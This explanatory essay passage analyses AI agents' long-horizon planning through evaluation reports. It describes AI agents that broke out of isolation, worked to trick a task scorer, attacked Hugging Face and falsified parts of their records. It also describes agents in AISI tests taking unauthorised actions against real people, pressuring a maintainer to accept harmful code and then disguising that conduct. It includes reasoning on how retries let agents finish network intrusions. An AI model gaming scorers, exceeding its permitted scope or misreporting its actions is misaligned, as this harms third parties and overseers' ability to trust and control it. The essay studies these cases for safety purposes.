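The simulated and real shops can't be compared by their profits, because the models, tools and customers differed. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark, notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The kinds of mistake agents make are more informative. A simulation's designers can include only the difficulties they think of, and few would have thought of an illegal onion contract. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and the second version of Vending-Bench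 draws on experience with such machines.

### Thirty-two steps through a network

Agents have done much better at long tasks inside computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an agent has to complete 32 steps to gain full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

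Such a task may need little advance prediction. Suppose each attempt at a step works half the time. With only one attempt per step, an agent would complete all 32 steps about once in four billion runs. With up to six independent attempts per step, it would finish 60% of the time, the same rate as the newer Mythos Preview. As in the earlier twenty-step example, feedback makes up for poor prediction. The real steps vary in difficulty and repeated attempts aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't measure the model's skill, but it does show that an agent could complete 32 steps in 60% of runs even if half its attempts failed.

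AISI also found that performance kept improving as it let the models process more text, up to a limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments). With more text, an agent can try more things and read more results. This fits the idea that persistence matters more than foresight in this setting, although the models could also have used the extra text to make more careful predictions.

However, the network had no active defenders, and the agent lost nothing by triggering an alarm. If every failed attempt in the invented example had a 10% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack, the agent's chance of finishing would drop from 60% to about 4%. To do better, it would have to predict which attempts will fail or attract attention. AISI is building defended networks, which should show how much of the success depended on being able to retry without penalty.

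### Seven hundred agents and a false belief

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what they did.

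Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored their answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any answer obtained improperly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had.

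METR thinks that most of the agents' messages between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack were about how to get around this imaginary check. The attack grew out of the same work and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer operated. The agents had based their false belief on a paper describing the test, so it wasn't foolish, but it is still the clearest failure of a world model in any of these cases.

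The agents did plenty of searching, but they had misunderstood the problem they were trying to solve. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, who often divided them up further. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

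The agents' misunderstanding didn't prevent the harm and may have caused much of it. They would have had less reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known that no such check existed. They were wrong about what the attack would gain them, but they could carry it out because they could test their methods and share results as they went. A planner whose world model is wrong about what its plan will achieve can therefore still be dangerous if it gets good feedback on each step.

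The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. Some of the communication was also missing from METR's data, and METR relied on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read much of the rest.

### The maintainer who said no

Later the same month, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and pressured the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as harmful and refused.

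The agent may have misjudged the maintainer, but the refusal doesn't prove it. An agent that thought its request had only a 5% chance of success would still have made it if it saw no downside to asking. In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, so even accurate predictions would have left them with poor options. AISI also can't be sure whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

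After someone challenged it in public, the agent tried to make its earlier conduct look harmless and considered starting again. It was correcting its plan, but retrying a plan is harder with people than with software because people remember the first attempt. A step the agent had taken to get around a restriction also set off a security alert, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A single refusal is weak evidence of how many people would refuse. If one maintainer in 20 would have agreed, an agent that approached 20 of them would have a 64% chance of finding at least one who would, provided the maintainers didn't warn each other. It wouldn't need to predict which one, much as the AI systems in the persuasion experiments could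 try dozens of claims on one listener without predicting which would work.

### An uprising that didn't happen

Human planners have risked far more than AI agents have on a forecast of how people would respond. On 17 April 1961, about 1,500 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days.

The CIA originally planned to build up guerrilla groups inside Cuba. By the time of the landing, no effective resistance existed, and the planners hoped that the invasion would set off an uprising. American intelligence put Castro's forces at 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militia, so the exiles needed a lot of help. The CIA had weapons ready for the 30,000 Cubans it expected to join them.

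*Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961), an internal CIA audit, concluded that the agency had no intelligence evidence that significant numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders. Studies already available within the government had clearly warned that the plan needed a calm reappraisal. The planners' world model was therefore less accurate than the available information would have allowed.

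One reason was that the project's main analysts worked for the people planning the invasion. *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998) reports the audit's finding that the analysts became too engrossed in the plan to judge it objectively, and nobody else was in a position to check their work. This resembles model exploitation, since the planners had a strong reason to believe the forecast that made their plan look promising.

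The operation also changed the population it relied on. Two days before the landing, the exiles' aircraft bombed Cuban airfields. Castro's government immediately arrested tens of thousands of suspected opponents, presumably including many of those most likely to join an uprising.

Tracy Barnes, a CIA officer who had helped to oversee the project, instead blamed President Kennedy's decision, on the eve of the landing, to cancel a second round of air strikes. Castro's remaining aircraft then destroyed ships carrying the exiles' ammunition. Barnes argued that the plan never had a fair chance and that the CIA's estimates might have proved accurate if the strikes had gone ahead. Kirkpatrick's audit had already rejected a similar defence, because the mass arrests showed how easily Castro could suppress an uprising. Both Kirkpatrick and a separate presidential inquiry doubted that so small a force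 could have held its 40-mile beachhead much longer, even with control of the air.

The historian Piero Gleijeses, whom Warner cites, offers a third explanation, that CIA leaders assumed Kennedy would send American troops if the exiles were about to lose. If so, their most damaging forecast was about Kennedy, who had publicly announced a few days before the invasion that the United States would not support it.

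Richard Bissell, who directed the operation, said afterwards that it would not have been sensible to plan the later stages in detail because the first stages were so hard to predict. That unpredictability is a good argument for a closed-loop plan, but such a plan needs options to switch to. Kirkpatrick found no satisfactory explanation for the lack of planning for the exiles' survival or rescue. The CIA had improvised successfully in Guatemala in 1954, when the army suddenly turned against the president after CIA headquarters had almost given up hope. That success may have made the planners too confident that events in Cuba would also turn in their favour.

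Two months after his audit, Kirkpatrick listed wider causes in *Memorandum from CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick to CIA Director McCone*. He wrote that the government had underestimated the size of the operation required, failed to plan for contingencies and refused to commit enough resources. Underestimating the operation was an error of prediction and neglecting contingencies was closer to a failure of search, but refusing resources was neither.

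### What goes unrecorded

Most of these cases are known because something went visibly wrong. An agent that quietly persuaded a maintainer, or predicted a refusal and gave up, would have left much less evidence to investigate. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

AISI's figures include the runs in which agents took no unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates can't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately removed safeguards and some of the tasks were faulty. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and reused things that an earlier agent had left behind.

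Better records would help more than a longer list of incidents. Developers could have an agent record, before each important action, its estimated chance of success and the alternatives it considered. If the agent had estimated a 90% chance that the maintainer would agree, its model of people would be suspect. An estimate of 5% with no alternatives listed would mean the problem was a shortage of options. Developers would have to store these records where the agent couldn't alter them, given what METR found in the July transcripts.
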